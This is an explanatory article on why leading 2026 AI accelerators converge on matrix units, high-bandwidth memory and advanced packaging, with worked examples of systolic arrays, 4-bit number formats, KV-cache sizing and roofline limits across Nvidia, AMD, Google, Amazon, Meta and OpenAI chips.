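# Convergence in AI accelerator design: matrix units, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

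## What is in an AI accelerator, and what counts as convergence?

An AI accelerator is a processor that runs the arithmetic of neural networks. Some accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed to draw images. Nvidia and AMD sell their GPUs to any buyer, which makes them merchant chips. Others are custom chips. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each designed at least one for their own data centres. Most of the leading accelerators of 2026, whether merchant or custom, have similar components. Their matrix units are circuit blocks dedicated to multiplying matrices. Their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. A dense layer of wiring, usually from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, connects the processor to the memory inside one package.

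### Matrix multiplication

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices of weights, which are numbers set during training. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake describes a transformer as a sequence of matrix multiplications with small element-by-element steps in between.

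A 2 by 2 product is enough to show the operation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The 19 is 1×5 + 2×7, which combines the first row on the left with the first column on the right. A chip computes it with two multiply-adds, starting a running total at zero, adding 1×5 and then adding 2×7. The answer has four entries, so the whole product takes eight multiply-adds. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds but involves only 2n² inputs, and each input is used n times. That is twice in this example, but 4,096 times for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. A chip that can fetch a number once and use it thousands of times spends most of its time computing.

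Matrix units do many multiply-adds at once. Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU), in service since 2015, did 65,536 (256 × 256) per clock cycle, according to *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019). Vendors count each multiply-add as two operations and quote speeds in petaflops (10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second).

How often a chip can reuse a number depends on what the model is doing. In training, the developer runs thousands of tokens at a time through the same weights, measures the error in the model's predictions, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights. Running the finished model (inference) has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all of the prompt's tokens in one pass, so it again uses each weight for many tokens. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time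 and cannot start on a token until the previous one exists. For a single user, the chip uses each weight it fetches during decode for only one multiply-add before it has to fetch another. This is why OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes prefill as compute-intensive and decode as constrained more by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives from memory.

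Decode also has to read the KV cache. In the attention step of each layer, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The chip multiplies the newest token's query by the keys of all earlier tokens, which gives a score for each, and uses the scores to take a weighted sum of the values. Old keys and values never change, so the system stores them instead of computing them again, and rereads the whole store for every new token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one user, with two bytes per number, as

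$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{tokens} \times 2 \text{ bytes}$$

The first 2 counts the keys and values, which the cache stores separately, and the heads are copies of the attention step that run in parallel. For Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at about 128,000, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights. Operators can recover some reuse of the weights by batching, which means decoding for many users together so that each fetched weight serves all of them. But each user has a separate cache, and Peake points out that with long conversations, reading the caches replaces reading the weights as the bottleneck.

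### The path of a number through the chip

During decode, a weight starts in an HBM stack, which is made of DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that computers use as main memory. A memory controller on the processor die (a single piece of silicon) fetches the weight and its neighbours across the package's wiring into SRAM, memory on the die itself that is much faster but holds far less. Engineers call this SRAM a cache if the hardware decides what stays in it, and usually a scratchpad if software decides. Hennessy and Patterson thought scratchpads suited accelerators well, because a neural network's memory accesses are predictable enough for a compiler to plan, and a scratchpad can use much less energy than a cache.

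The weight moves from SRAM into the matrix unit, which in many designs is a systolic array (a grid of cells that pass numbers to adjacent cells). The matrix unit multiplies the weight by a number belonging to the current token and adds the product to a running total in a small store called the accumulator. A separate vector unit then carries out the element-by-element steps. The result goes back to SRAM for the next layer to use, and if it is a new key or value, it also goes to HBM to join the KV cache. During inference, the chip overwrites the SRAM copy of the weight without writing it back to HBM, then fetches the weight again for the next token. During training, it writes the updated weight back to HBM. When a model is too big for one accelerator, partial results also cross the scale-up network, the fast links that let a group of accelerators work almost as one machine.

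Most of the energy goes to moving data. Patel and Singh put a 64-bit read from off-chip DRAM at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and a floating-point operation on the chip at a few picojoules. Those figures describe a manufacturing process several generations old, so the exact ratio may not hold for a 2026 chip, but the gap is large enough that moving data would still use more energy even if the ratio were far off.

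### Number formats and peak speeds

One way to move less data is to write each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves traffic and storage, and going to 4 halves them again. Numbers with fewer bits also need smaller multipliers, but they are less precise. The usual 4-bit floating-point format, FP4, has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, and can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, compare it to a tiny ruler with fifteen marks. If one ruler has to cover a whole weight matrix, a few large values stretch it so far that most of the small ones round to zero.

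Block formats give each small group of numbers a shared scale that multiplies every number in the group. MXFP4, an open industry format, has one scale for every 32 values, and the scale must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 has one for every 16 values and stores it as an 8-bit floating-point number, so the scale can also fall between powers of two. NVFP4 also adds one scale for the whole matrix.

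Suppose the largest value in a group is 0.9. The ideal scale would be 0.15, which maps 0.9 exactly to 6, the largest value the 4-bit format can store. The closest scales available in MXFP4 are 0.125 and 0.25. With 0.25, the value becomes 3.6, rounds to 4 and reads back as 1.0. With 0.125, it becomes 7.2, which is too large to store, so the chip stores 6 and reads back 0.75. NVFP4 can use 0.15625 (leaving the matrix-wide scale aside), and the value reads back as 0.9375. The finer scale takes more memory, with NVFP4 needing about 4.5 bits per value and MXFP4 about 4.25.

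Both formats are in use. More than 90% of the parameters in OpenAI's larger open-weight GPT-OSS model are in MXFP4, and Huang and colleagues say this is why the model, with about 120 billion parameters, fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* reports that converting the DeepSeek-R1 model from 8 bits to NVFP4 reduced accuracy by 1% or less on key language tasks, though this is Nvidia's test of its own format and covers only one model.

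A peak speed therefore means little without its number format. For its Rubin GPU, Nvidia lists 4 petaflops at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and two figures at 4 bits, a dense peak of 35 and a sparse peak of 50. A dense peak counts every multiply-add. A sparse peak assumes that a fixed share of the numbers are zeros, which the hardware can skip because multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result. Rubin uses a 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four values are zero. At Hot Chips 2026, a conference for processor designers, Nvidia said that operators switch sparsity on with a flag and that most models need no changes, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The supporting accuracy results also came from Nvidia. Choosing the dense or sparse figure can reverse a ranking. AMD lists up to 40 petaflops at 4 bits for its MI455X, which is more than Rubin's dense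 peak but less than its sparse one. Dense peaks seem safer for comparison because they don't depend on whether a given model stays accurate with the required zeros.

### The chips of 2026

Eight chips from seven companies make up the core of the comparison.

- Nvidia's Rubin is a merchant GPU for training and inference. AI labs and cloud companies buy it, mostly in racks of 72.
- AMD's MI455X is the other merchant GPU. AMD says that OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle are adopting racks of it, StorageReview reports.
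- Google's TPU 8t (for training) and TPU 8i (for inference) are custom chips. Broadcom and MediaTek are Google's design partners, the firms that help turn a design into a manufactured product, and Tom's Hardware reports that Google planned to offer both chips to its cloud customers during 2026.
- Amazon's Trainium3 began shipping in December 2025. Anthropic is the best-known user of the Trainium line, with its Claude models running on more than a million of the chips by Peake's account.
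- Microsoft's Maia 200 belongs to a line that Microsoft designs for Azure, its cloud service.
- Meta's MTIA 400 belongs to a line that Meta started in 2020 for its internal workloads, at first the models that recommend content.
- OpenAI's Jalapeño is for inference only. OpenAI (2026) developed it with Broadcom and the equipment maker Celestica, and planned to start deploying it by the end of 2026.

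Some companies both design and buy accelerators. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all design them, and AMD lists all three as customers. Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice-president of hardware, told Axios that Jalapeño is one part of the company's supply, along with chips from Nvidia and AMD (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

### What was supposed to happen

The similarity is surprising because two of the most eminent people in the field had forecast variety. In their June 2018 Turing Lecture, which accompanies computing's highest award, John Hennessy and David Patterson argued that general-purpose processors had almost stopped getting faster, with gains down to about 3% a year, and that further progress would have to come from processors tailored to one kind of work. They wrote that the next decade would bring "a Cambrian explosion of novel computer architectures". They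 could already point to competing approaches: Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Microsoft's field-programmable gate arrays (chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), several approaches at Intel, and the work of dozens of startups. They thought it was too early to pick a winner and expected the market to decide which approaches would last.

They were right, judging by the number of designs. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a hundred accelerators, cards and systems, including analog chips and processors with hundreds of small cores. Peake also thinks the forecast came true, but counts only four kinds of architecture with real deployment: GPUs, systolic-array chips such as TPUs and Trainium, and the unusual designs of two startups, Cerebras and Groq. Microsoft went from programmable chips to Maia. Most of the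 variety is therefore among the designs people have tried, while the chips that the largest companies install in bulk have converged.

### Four meanings of convergence

"Convergence" can mean at least four things. The later questions test each meaning separately because a chip may resemble its rivals in one sense and differ in another, as Jalapeño, the newest design on the list, does.

The weakest meaning of convergence is that chips have the same parts. Jalapeño clearly meets this definition. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes a chip with the latest generation of HBM, a systolic array and MXFP4 arithmetic, in a TSMC package.

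Having the same internal organisation is a stronger claim. It concerns how the cores, the on-chip memories and the wiring between them fit together, and whether hardware or software moves the data. Here Jalapeño is unusual. Each group of its cores has a short path to its own slice of HBM, and the cores rely on a cache where, according to Shan and colleagues, all other accelerators use scratchpads. (That contrast is probably too sharp, since Nvidia's GPUs have caches as well.)

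Companies can also converge on the same suppliers. This is weak evidence that their designs are similar, and it matters mainly because shared suppliers can become shared bottlenecks. In *AI Accelerators*, Babbage (2024) surveyed a varied set of chips, many from startups, and found that TSMC made almost all of them. Jalapeño and Google's TPUs share both a manufacturer and a design partner, Broadcom.

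The most demanding meaning of convergence is interchangeability, which means that a buyer could move a model from one chip to another without much cost or delay. Competition and prices depend on this far more than on whether two block diagrams look alike. Jalapeño does poorly by this standard because it isn't designed for training and OpenAI plans to install it in its own infrastructure. OpenAI also says that every new family of models still needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation on one kind of chip. But its engineers used AI to write such kernels, and within two months they achieved high performance on three open-weight models that weren't in the original production plan. If other companies can do the same on other chips, interchangeability may come to depend less on how similar the hardware is.

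## How do matrix units work, and how do they differ?

An ordinary processor core can multiply matrices, but inefficiently. For each multiply-add, or each short row of them, it has to fetch and decode an instruction, read the inputs from registers and write back the result. Norman Jouppi, one of the designers of Google's TPUs, says this overhead takes most of the energy when a general-purpose processor multiplies matrices. In his talk *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), he put the energy for an 8-bit addition at only 0.03 picojoules, even on an old 45-nanometre chip.

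Matrix multiplication makes it easy to spread the overhead over many operations. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes 2n³ operations on 3n² values, counting both the inputs and the results. That is 2n/3 operations per value, which grows from about 171 when n is 256 to about 2,731 when n is 4,096. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of How To Scale Your Model, notes that few other algorithms have this property.

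The order of the steps also doesn't depend on the data, so a single instruction can start many of them. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a 12-byte instruction in Google's first TPU that multiplies a batch of inputs, each a row of 256 numbers, by a 256 × 256 block of weights. With 200 rows, the batch size of one of Google's production models at the time, the instruction starts 13 million multiply-adds. Control logic took up only 2% of the chip's die.

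### A systolic array, cycle by cycle

In a weight-stationary systolic array, each cell holds one weight and keeps it while inputs stream past. Inputs move from left to right and running totals move from top to bottom. Take this product, with inputs on the left (one row per token) and weights in the middle:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\4&5&6\\7&8&9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&3\\1&4&2\\3&2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}13&15&10\\31&36&28\\49&57&46\end{pmatrix}$$

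The array first loads the nine weights into its nine cells, in the same layout as above. The first column of inputs (1, 4, 7) then enters the top row of cells, one number per cycle. The second column (2, 5, 8) enters the middle row one cycle later, and the third (3, 6, 9) enters the bottom row one cycle after that.

In cycle 1, the input 1 enters the top left cell, which holds the weight 2, and the cell computes 1×2 = 2. In cycle 2, this total moves down to the next cell, which holds the weight 1, as the input 2 arrives from the left. The cell adds 2×1 and gets 4. Meanwhile, the input 1 moves one cell to the right, where it starts the total for the next column, and the input 4 enters the top left cell to start the next row of results. In cycle 3, the total of 4 moves down to the bottom left cell, which holds the weight 3, as the input 3 arrives. The cell adds 3×3 and gets 13, the first finished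 result, which leaves the array.

| Cycle | Cells at work | Results that leave the array |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 3 | none |
| 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 7 | 15, 31 |
| 5 | 6 | 10, 36, 49 |
| 6 | 3 | 28, 57 |
| 7 | 1 | 46 |

The array does all 27 multiply-adds after reading only 18 numbers from memory, nine inputs and nine weights. Reading two numbers separately for each multiply-add would take 54 reads. The cells also don't decode instructions, so each needs only a multiplier, an adder and storage for a few numbers.

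Over the seven cycles, though, the cells do less than half of the multiply-adds they could (27 of 63), because the array has to fill up and drain. With 300 rows of input instead of three, the same array would take 304 cycles and be 99% busy. The next block of weights can also follow right behind the last inputs, so in a long calculation the array only has to fill once.

Google's first TPU had the same arrangement with 256 rows and 256 columns. In each cycle, 256 inputs enter and 256 totals leave. At 700 million cycles per second, the array's 65,536 multiply-adds per cycle come to 92 trillion operations per second. A new block of weights takes 256 cycles to load, so the array loads a second block while working with the first. This hides the delay only if the array has at least 256 rows of inputs to process with the first block. When a matrix has more than 256 rows or columns, the software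 cuts it into tiles and the chip adds up the partial results in its accumulators.

### From one chip to all of them

Researchers first proposed systolic arrays in the 1970s, but by Jouppi's account mainstream computer architects largely forgot them. Google took up the idea in 2013, after projecting that it would have to double its data centres to handle speech recognition if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months.

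Jouppi (2024), in *ML*, recalls proposing a more specialised TPU, with a circuit hardwired for convolution, then the main operation in image recognition. The idea lasted a day, because the sizes of convolutions kept changing. Within a couple of years, image recognition was only a small part of the TPU's work. He now thinks it was better to give up the last 10 to 20% of optimisation than to risk a chip that was obsolete after a year.

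Google's first TPU could only run models that had already been trained. To build the second, which could also train models, its designers started from a vector processor (one that applies each instruction to a whole row of numbers) and added matrix operations. Nvidia similarly added matrix units to the GPU. Its 2017 Volta design had the first tensor cores, each of which multiplied 4 by 4 matrices with 64 multiply-adds per cycle. Google announced its second TPU soon afterwards, and The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google's New Second-Generation TPU* said the announcement drew attention away from Volta. AMD added matrix cores to its GPUs in 2020.

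### Many small units or a few large ones

The leading chips of 2026 all have matrix units, but the units vary widely in number and size. Nvidia's Rubin has 896, called tensor cores, while Amazon's Trainium3 has eight, called tensor engines. Going by the companies' peak speeds at 8 bits, each tensor engine is about as fast as 16 tensor cores.

Nvidia and AMD put many small matrix units inside programmable cores. Nvidia's Rubin has 224 of these cores, called streaming multiprocessors, each with four matrix units called tensor cores. A streaming multiprocessor runs ordinary programs as many parallel threads, and its tensor cores handle the matrix multiplications. The hardware distributes work among the programmable cores as the program runs.

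Nvidia has made its matrix units bigger over time. When a chip multiplies an M by K matrix by a K by N matrix, each entry in the result is a sum of K products. For each entry, Rubin's tensor cores process twice as many of these products per cycle as those of the previous generation, Blackwell, so Nvidia says a multiplication that took four rounds on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. This helps most when operators split a model across many GPUs, because each GPU then often has fewer entries to compute while K stays large.

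AMD's MI455X has 256 programmable cores on eight compute dies, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The GPU also has a Tensor Data Mover, which copies data into a core's local memory in the background without using the registers. Nvidia's Tensor Memory Accelerator does a similar job. These engines make GPUs somewhat more like custom chips, where software plans nearly all of the data movement in advance.

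Google and Amazon use a few large systolic arrays with software-managed memory. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* describes this design, together with a compiler that schedules work ahead of time, as the core idea of every TPU. The control hardware can then be very small. In one TPU design, a single control core directs four matrix units and 2,048 vector arithmetic units. *How To Scale Your Model* describes this as a source of efficiency, but also a limit on computations whose steps depend on the data.

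Trainium3 has eight cores, called NeuronCores, each with one 128 by 128 systolic array. Three more engines in each core handle vectors, element-by-element functions and general-purpose code. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* lists two SRAM buffers per core, both controlled by software. The larger, SBUF, holds 32 mebibytes of inputs and results. PSUM holds 2 mebibytes and collects the systolic array's running totals.

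A multiplication on Trainium goes as follows:

1. The program copies tiles of both matrices from HBM to SBUF.
2. An instruction called LoadStationary puts a block of up to 128 by 128 numbers, such as weights, into the array.
3. MultiplyMoving streams up to 512 columns of the other matrix past that block, and the totals land in PSUM. A full-size pass does 8.4 million multiply-adds.
4. If K is more than 128, the program repeats steps 2 and 3 with the next tiles, and PSUM adds the new totals to the old ones.
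5. The program copies the finished block to SBUF and from there to HBM, or leaves it in SBUF for the next operation.

Short input streams are as inefficient here as in the 3 by 3 example. On the first Trainium chip, successive MultiplyMoving instructions started at least 64 cycles apart, according to AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI*. Decode for a single user has only one column of inputs, so the array would run at about 1/64 of its peak speed even with the weights already loaded.

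Software control also means that a bad plan can make a program much slower. In *NeuronMLP*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) multiplied three matrices in a row on a first-generation Trainium chip. Two separate multiplications took 1.57 milliseconds. A merged program that never sent the intermediate result to HBM took 18.06 milliseconds. Whole rows of the output didn't fit in SBUF, so the program worked in strips and computed the same intermediate values 16 times. The final version keeps those values in SBUF for reuse. With slightly compressed weights, it was on average 1.35 times as fast as Amazon's matrix multiplication kernel.

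Amazon's compiler for Trainium doesn't always produce the fastest program. *Axon* (Kothari, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for better ones automatically. On single operations, its programs were up to 3.7 times as fast as the compiler's. In one example, a model scales its inputs and then multiplies them by weights. The tool found that the scaling could come after the multiplication, so the tensor engine can start immediately while the other engines compute the scaling factors.

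Meta's MTIA 400 uses a third layout. ServeTheHome's *Meta's MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a compute die with an 8 by 6 grid of processing elements and a spare row in case some are defective. Each element is a small processor with a dot-product engine for matrix multiplication, a unit for special functions and two general-purpose CPU cores. A dot-product engine multiplies several pairs of numbers and adds the products. It could compute 1×2 + 2×1 + 3×3 = 13 in one step, while a systolic array passes the running total through three cells. Several processing elements can also split a long sum between them and then add their partial sums.

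These differences affect how easily programmers can use the same tools on different chips. Kothari and colleagues say their tool could work on another chip with a design like Trainium's if someone described that chip's instructions and limits. They don't expect this to work for MTIA, Microsoft's Maia or GPUs without rethinking parts of the method, because these chips execute programs differently.

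### The right size for an array

Larger arrays waste more work on matrices whose dimensions aren't multiples of the array's width. A 256-wide array must pad a 320-by-320 weight matrix with zeros to 512 by 512, so 39% of the work is useful. A 128-wide array pads the same matrix to 384 by 384, and 69% of the work is useful.

| Size of square weight matrix | Useful work, 128-wide array | Useful work, 256-wide array |
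|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100% | 25% |
| 320 | 69% | 39% |
| 640 | 100% | 69% |
| 4,160 | 97% | 91% |

For big matrices the loss is small, and model designers can avoid it by choosing dimensions that are multiples of 256. But when operators split a model across many chips, each chip's piece of a matrix can still be small. If 64 chips evenly split a matrix with 4,096 columns, each gets 64, which fill half the width of a 128-wide array and a quarter of a 256-wide one.

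The number of tokens can cause padding too. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) notes that a compiler that plans everything in advance needs to know the input length. Service operators can pad every request to the longest length, which wastes computation, or group requests of similar length, which makes the serving software more complicated.

A larger array reuses each input more. Doubling its width quadruples the number of multiply-adds per cycle but only doubles the number of inputs it needs. Four 128-wide arrays have the same peak speed as one 256-wide array, but together they take in 512 inputs per cycle instead of 256 and put out twice as many totals. They therefore need more SRAM reads and writes, which use more energy than the arithmetic. According to Jouppi (2025), the 256-wide array uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy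 overhead of each operation more than tenfold. Adjacent cells also connect directly, so the wires are short.

Google's first TPU had a 256-wide array, several later generations had 128-wide arrays, and the sixth-generation TPU v6e went back to 256. Amazon has stayed at 128. For the 320 by 320 matrix, four 128-wide arrays would be about 1.8 times as fast as one 256-wide array. For a model whose matrices have thousands of rows and columns on every chip, the larger array's lower energy use probably matters more.

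### Narrower numbers, faster chips

Much of the recent growth in peak speeds comes from using fewer bits per number. Google's first TPU already ran faster with fewer bits, reaching full speed when both inputs had 8 bits, half speed when one had 16 and a quarter when both did. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication.

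Training needed a wider range of values than 8-bit integers offer, so for its second TPU Google adopted bfloat16 (BF16), the first 16 bits of an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number. Google's software already stored numbers that way to save space. Jouppi (2025) thinks the main benefit was compatibility, since a model could train on CPUs, GPUs or TPUs with the same results. Google's competitors have since added BF16 to their own chips, including Trainium and Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs.

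AWS's Trainium3 has nearly twice the peak 8-bit speed of Trainium2, without a bigger array. *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 2,517 teraflops at 8 bits, up from 1,299, while the 16-bit peak is almost the same, at 671 teraflops against 667. Each cell of the array does one multiply-add per cycle with 16-bit numbers but four with 8-bit ones. The 128 by 128 array therefore does 65,536 multiply-adds per cycle at 8 bits, as many as Google's first TPU, but it runs at 2.4 billion cycles per second instead of 0.7 billion.

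The fourfold gain depends on the shape of the matrices. The four multiply-adds in a cell all belong to the same sum, so one pass can cover a K of up to 512 at 8 bits, compared with 128 at 16 bits. If K is 320, the array needs three passes at 16 bits but only one at 8 bits, so the speed-up is threefold.

Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the peak speed of Rubin and the MI455X. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that 4-bit arithmetic also doubles the throughput of the TPU 8t's matrix units. On Trainium3, 4-bit numbers are no faster than 8-bit ones, although they still save memory and bandwidth. Not every function can run at 4 bits, as Google acknowledged at Hot Chips 2026 (ServeTheHome, 2026), so a chip still has to handle a mixture of formats efficiently.

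The companies' number formats have largely converged. Trainium3, the MI455X and the MTIA 400 all support the open MX formats at 4 and 8 bits, and Nvidia's GPUs have supported them since Blackwell. For 4-bit work, Nvidia promotes its own NVFP4, which uses smaller groups of numbers and finer scales. AMD seems to be moving in the same direction. The MI455X allows groups of 16 as well as 32, and it adds a fractional scale for MXFP4, where the standard has only powers of two. Meta has added its own training format, with one scale for each 16 by 16 block of 8-bit numbers. A model in standard MXFP4 can therefore keep its number format on several companies' chips, but one that relies on NVFP4 or on AMD's or Meta's additions may need converting.

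### How busy the units are

A matrix unit reaches its peak speed only if it is never idle. At an Amazon conference in December 2025, Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's work on running its models on Trainium, showed a kernel that carries out the attention step together with the matrix multiplications before and after it. Once his team had optimised it, the kernel kept the tensor engine about 60% utilised on Trainium2 and over 90% on Trainium3, according to an automatically generated transcript that Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

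Before one of the optimisations, the tensor engine kept stopping while the vector engine moved results from one memory to another in many small steps. Anthropic's engineers rewrote the kernel to use fewer, larger steps, which made attention 13% faster.

The improvement on Trainium3 has a lot to do with softmax, the part of attention that turns scores into weights by computing exponentials. Softmax runs outside the matrix unit and at higher precision, so narrower numbers don't speed it up. Suppose the matrix multiplications in attention take 4 milliseconds and softmax takes 3, and the two overlap, so the matrix unit is always busy. If 8-bit arithmetic cuts the multiplications to 1 millisecond, softmax still takes 3, and the matrix unit is idle two-thirds of the time. Trainium3 has a new instruction that computes exponentials four times as fast, which in this example would cut softmax to 0.75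 milliseconds and keep the matrix unit busy again.

Other companies responded to the same problem in much the same way. Rubin computes 16-bit exponentials at four times Blackwell's rate, AMD gave the MI455X a new unit for such functions, and Google rebalanced the TPU 8t's vector unit so that more of its work overlaps with matrix multiplication. These changes are some of the better evidence that internal organisation is converging, because the companies agree on which supporting circuits must grow with the matrix units.

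AMD also reports a measured speed for the MI455X of 20 petaflops at 4 bits, about half of the chip's peak of 40. This doesn't show that the MI455X is less efficient than Trainium3, because Gray's figure is for a single kernel that he chose for a talk at Amazon's own event. His figure also seems to measure how much of the time the tensor engine is busy, while AMD's measures how much arithmetic the chip does.

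A matrix unit can't stay busy if the weights arrive too slowly, even with a perfect kernel. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six production models that Jouppi and colleagues tested on Google's first TPU. They estimated that giving the TPU the faster memory of an Nvidia GPU of the time would have tripled the speed it achieved in practice.

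## Why do most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory?

The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, shows when memory limits a chip and when arithmetic does. Suppose a calculation takes W operations and moves D bytes between memory and the processor. A chip with a peak of P operations per second and a bandwidth of B bytes per second needs at least W/P seconds for the arithmetic and at least D/B seconds for the transfers. At best the two overlap completely, and the calculation takes as long as the slower one. Its speed in operations per second is therefore

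$$\text{speed}\le\min(P,\;B\times I),\qquad I=\frac{W}{D}$$

The arithmetic intensity, I, is the number of operations per byte. The two limits are equal when I = P/B, which is the chip's balance point. Adding matrix units wouldn't speed up a calculation below the balance point, and adding bandwidth wouldn't speed up one above it. A graph of the limit against I slopes upwards to the balance point and is flat after it.

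Nvidia's Rubin has a dense 4-bit peak of 35 petaflops and an announced bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second (TB/s), so its balance point is about 1,600 operations per byte. Decode for a single user performs far fewer operations per byte than that.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on one chip

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights of 4 bits each, the chip has to read 35 gigabytes to produce one token. At a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s, that takes 1.59 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 630 tokens per second, however fast the matrix units are.

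Each weight takes half a byte and needs one multiply-add (two operations), so the arithmetic intensity is 4 operations per byte. That is 0.25% of the balance point. With batching, the intensity rises by 4 for each user and reaches the balance point at about 400 users.

| Users | Time to read weights | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
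| 1 | 1.59 ms | 0.004 ms | 629 | 629 |
| 100 | 1.59 ms | 0.4 ms | 629 | 62,900 |
| 400 | 1.59 ms | 1.6 ms | 625 | 250,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.59 ms | 4 ms | 250 | 250,000 |

Up to 400 users, the extra output is nearly free. Prefill gets the same benefit from a single user with a long prompt.

Including the KV cache, which the table leaves out, changes the result a lot. With 16-bit numbers, the cache of Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.34 gigabytes per user at 4,096 tokens. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so after the weights it has room for the caches of 188 users, less than half of the 400. With that many users, the chip has to read essentially all of its memory for each step, which takes 13 milliseconds. Total output is therefore at most 14,400 tokens per second, about 6% of what the matrix units could support.

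Adding users wouldn't fix this even if their caches fit in memory, because each user needs a separate cache. In this model, eight queries share each cached key or value, so every two-byte number is used in eight multiply-adds (16 operations), or 8 operations per byte at any batch size. In a conversation of about 128,000 tokens, one user's cache is bigger than the 4-bit weights, and that user's limit falls from 630 tokens per second to about 280.

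Model designers have changed the attention step to shrink the cache. GPT-3 stored separate keys and values for every head, and Patel and Singh calculate that its cache would take up 19.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens. Llama's cache is much smaller, mainly because groups of heads share keys and values. DeepSeek's models store a compressed version instead, which cuts the cache roughly tenfold compared with storing separate keys and values. In Patel and Singh's view, these changes are a response to hardware, and each one makes decode faster but the model more complicated.

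Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces memory reads for a single user but makes batching less effective. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token. Different users need different experts, so with a large batch the chip reads nearly all the weights, but each weight serves only some of the users. By the same calculation as before, which leaves out the caches, Rubin would need about 1,440 users to reach its balance point with this model.

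Training reuses weights far more than decode does, so arithmetic speed limits it more often. But Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) point out in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, requires models to generate a lot of text, which is decode. They also expect more memory to help only temporarily, because developers soon build models that fill it.

### The energy of a memory access

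Memory also affects power use, because a DRAM read takes far more energy than an arithmetic operation. Patel and Singh cite figures from the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz, but these describe 45-nanometre-class chips and are too high for HBM. Even at the lower end of his range, 1,300 picojoules per 64-bit read, the memory of OpenAI's Jalapeño would draw about 2,500 watts at its full 15.4 TB/s, while Shan and colleagues give the power rating of the whole chip as 700 watts. HBM must therefore use less than 30% of that energy per read, partly because the data travels such a short distance.

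HBM still uses a large part of an accelerator's power budget. Nvidia estimates that cutting HBM power by 15% would make room for up to 15,000 more accelerators in a 1-gigawatt data centre, if each accelerator draws 2,000 watts. A gigawatt can power 500,000 such accelerators, so the saving is about 3%, which implies that HBM accounts for around a fifth of each accelerator's power.

### How an HBM stack works

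An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies, usually 8 or 12, stacked on a logic die called the base die. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias carry signals and power through the dies. To read a weight, the processor's memory controller sends the weight's address to the base die, which passes the request up to the right DRAM die. The data comes back down the vias, and the base die sends it across the package's wiring to the processor.

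HBM gets its bandwidth from having many wires, each running at a modest speed. An HBM3E stack, the generation before HBM4, has more than 1,000 wires to the processor. A circuit board or an ordinary package has no room for that many, so HBM needs a dense wiring layer like the one in CoWoS. The stacks also have to sit right at the edge of the processor die. Patel and colleagues say that normally only two of the four edges are available, because the other two handle the chip's outside connections. With so little room along the edges, designers add capacity by making the stacks taller.

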